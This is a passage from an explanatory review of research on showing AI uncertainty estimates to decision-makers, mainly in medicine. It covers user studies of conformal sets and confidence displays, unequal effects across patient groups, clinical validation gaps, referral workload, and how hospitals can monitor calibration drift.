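| Hard, altered, sets averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

On hard altered images, people did better with conformal sets than with the other displays, but for the longest sets they did just as well with no help. About 90% of the sets for these images contained the right label, yet people chose it only about half the time. On easy altered images, people were right 80% of the time with conformal sets and 90% of the time when they saw only the top label. The researchers selected 80 images to balance easy and hard cases, so the overall averages do not predict the benefit in ordinary use.

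A set also leaves out information that a decision may need. With a threshold of 0.10, class probabilities of 0.84 and 0.11 give the same two-label set as probabilities of 0.50 and 0.48, although a doctor might reasonably act differently in the two cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues more generally that the best way for a person to use a conformal set is not well defined. Calibrated probabilities, by contrast, can be used directly in a cost calculation like the one above.

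Another option is to let people choose only from the set. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) applies this idea to a series of decisions in a simple wildfire-fighting game. The method is designed so that people using it do at least as well, on average, as they or the AI would alone. A large human study supports this approach, but it covers only one game.

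### Equal coverage can widen gaps between groups

Calibrating each patient group separately gives every group the same coverage guarantee. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues found in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) that this can make the benefit to human decisions less equal across groups. In their trial, 600 people identified occupations from photographs or short biographies, or emotions from voice recordings.

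In the photograph task, the model's accuracy differed by 22 percentage points between age groups. Ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for photographs of younger people and by 8% for older people. With separate calibration, the odds rose by 37% for younger people and fell by 9% for older people. The figures for older people were not statistically significant on their own, but separate calibration widened the gap between groups in all three tasks.

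The likely reason is that conformal prediction has to list more labels to reach 90% coverage in a group where the model is weak, and long lists help people less. Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for equal set sizes across groups. Their evidence is a correlation across nine combinations of task and method. Equal set sizes would also make the sets for the harder group miss the right answer more often, which matters less if people treat the set as a suggestion than if they must choose from it.

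### Five ways of communicating performance

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared simpler messages. In the study, 272 people judged from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. One group had no AI help, and four groups saw the predictions of a model that was right 80% of the time. Each person made 40 decisions that counted and learned after each one whether it was right.

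| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI help | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |

The researchers grouped similar people by training a decision tree to predict the model's mistakes, then reported the model's accuracy within each branch. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help. This is weaker evidence against stating overall accuracy than it seems, because the difference between stating overall accuracy and stating accuracy on similar people was 1.9 percentage points, only slightly more than its standard error.

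The model was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. Behzad and colleagues chose these eight so that the model's confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both suitably low in four cases and misleadingly high in the other four. When the figures were low, showing either one made people less likely to accept the wrong prediction than showing the prediction alone. When the figures were high, the odds of accepting it were 2.8 times as high with the confidence and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy on similar people. The net benefit in another system would therefore depend on how often its uncertainty estimates were misleading.

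*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by several of the same researchers, uses this study to make recommendations for doctors. Its abstract describes accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results do not support this well, because people shown that information followed the confident errors more often than people shown the prediction alone. They followed them less often than people shown the model's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. The participants were members of the public, so the study does not show how doctors would respond.

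### Clinical tests and routine use

Doctors have reason to want uncertainty estimates. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complains, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." But most clinical studies test the estimates themselves rather than the decisions doctors make with them.

Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026), in *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, trained ensembles of evidential networks on 1,655 MRI scans to outline meningiomas, a type of brain tumour. Their method is therefore not post-hoc. On 68 other scans, the uncertain areas matched regions that neuroradiologists considered ambiguous, and the intervals for tumour volume were well calibrated. The outlines were also accurate in 353 patients from outside the original data. These results do not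 show that doctors using the outlines and intervals choose better treatments.

The evidence for post-hoc methods has similar gaps. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal sets with several experts' labels for the same images of cervical cells. The sets reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones too. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* used conformal sets to map where a model's outlines of body structures were doubtful, which helped remove false detections. The researchers had not validated the method in clinical practice, and they could not apply it directly to commercial systems because it required softmax outputs.

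In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of a model's outlines, with and without uncertainty information. With it, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Trust rose most among the least experienced physicians. Greater trust and faster review are benefits only if physicians still notice wrong outlines, which neither figure measures.

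Studies of systems in routine use are rarer still. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of 25 earlier reviews, found that only some of them focused on evidence from systems that were in operation or were followed over time. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* examined 34 systematic reviews and found no sign of routine, regulated use of AI for clinical decisions. Those reviews mostly reported AUROC and were inconsistent in reporting calibration. Both papers cover medical AI in general and do not count uses of uncertainty estimates. But if few studies follow medical AI into routine use, even fewer can show whether its uncertainty estimates improve care.

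### Overloaded reviewers and unequal referral

A referral system can fail even if its threshold was right at the start. Suppose a hospital's model processes 200 scans a day and refers 10% of them to doctors, who can review 25 a day. After a new scanner arrives, the model's confidence falls and it refers 25% of scans, or 50 a day. After 20 working days, 500 scans are waiting for review.

The hospital could lower the threshold until the workload fits, but the earlier bound on the error rate would no longer apply. It could instead refer the most doubtful 12.5% of scans each day, which keeps the workload constant but lets the error rate among answered cases vary with the difficulty of the scans. A hospital with a fixed number of doctors therefore cannot guarantee both a maximum error rate and a maximum waiting time when the data change.

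Referral can also burden some groups more than others. If the model is less confident about older patients, a single confidence threshold might refer 40% of them but only 10% of younger patients. The model's answers could be equally accurate for both groups, but older patients would still wait longer for theirs. A lower threshold for older patients would shorten their wait but expose them to more errors. The overall referral rate would not show the difference between groups, so the hospital has to record referrals and waiting times by group.

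### What monitoring requires

Calibration can drift between checks. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, a viewpoint article, argues that health systems should require evidence of calibration and monitor how it changes, and that acceptable levels depend on context.

Some warning signs require no labels. An operator can track the referral rate, the average confidence, the size of prediction sets and the distance of new inputs from the training data. A sudden change in any of them suggests that the inputs have changed, but conditional shift can leave all of them unchanged.

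To detect that kind of change, the hospital needs to know the correct answers, including for cases the system answered itself. If doctors check only the referred scans, the hospital learns nothing about the system's confident errors. Doctors should therefore also check a random sample of the answered cases, without seeing the system's answers.

Changes take longer to detect when fewer cases are checked. Suppose the error rate among answered cases rises from 1% to 3%, and doctors check 100 answered cases a month. An alarm that requires at least four errors would go off in about 2% of months before the rise but only 35% of months after it, so the average wait for an alarm would be almost three months. If doctors checked 400 cases a month and the alarm required at least nine errors, the false-alarm rate would be similar, and the chance of detecting the rise in any one month would be about 85%.

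*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after building it, distinguishes monitoring in use from silent evaluation, in which the system processes current cases but does not influence care. Before patients depend on the system, a hospital can use silent evaluation to measure the system's referral rate and its error rate on the cases it answers under the hospital's own conditions, but not to learn how doctors will respond to the uncertainty estimates.

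Guidelines mainly concern what researchers should report. *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media* recommends that diagnostic studies report how often a system gives an uncertain output and, if it gives probabilities, whether these match the outcomes. It refers readers to STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI for reporting such studies, DECIDE-AI for early clinical evaluations, and CONSORT-AI for trials. It recommends that early evaluations record how clinicians respond and which errors the AI introduces. Reporting guidelines do not set a maximum error rate or a schedule for recalibration, so each hospital has to choose its own.
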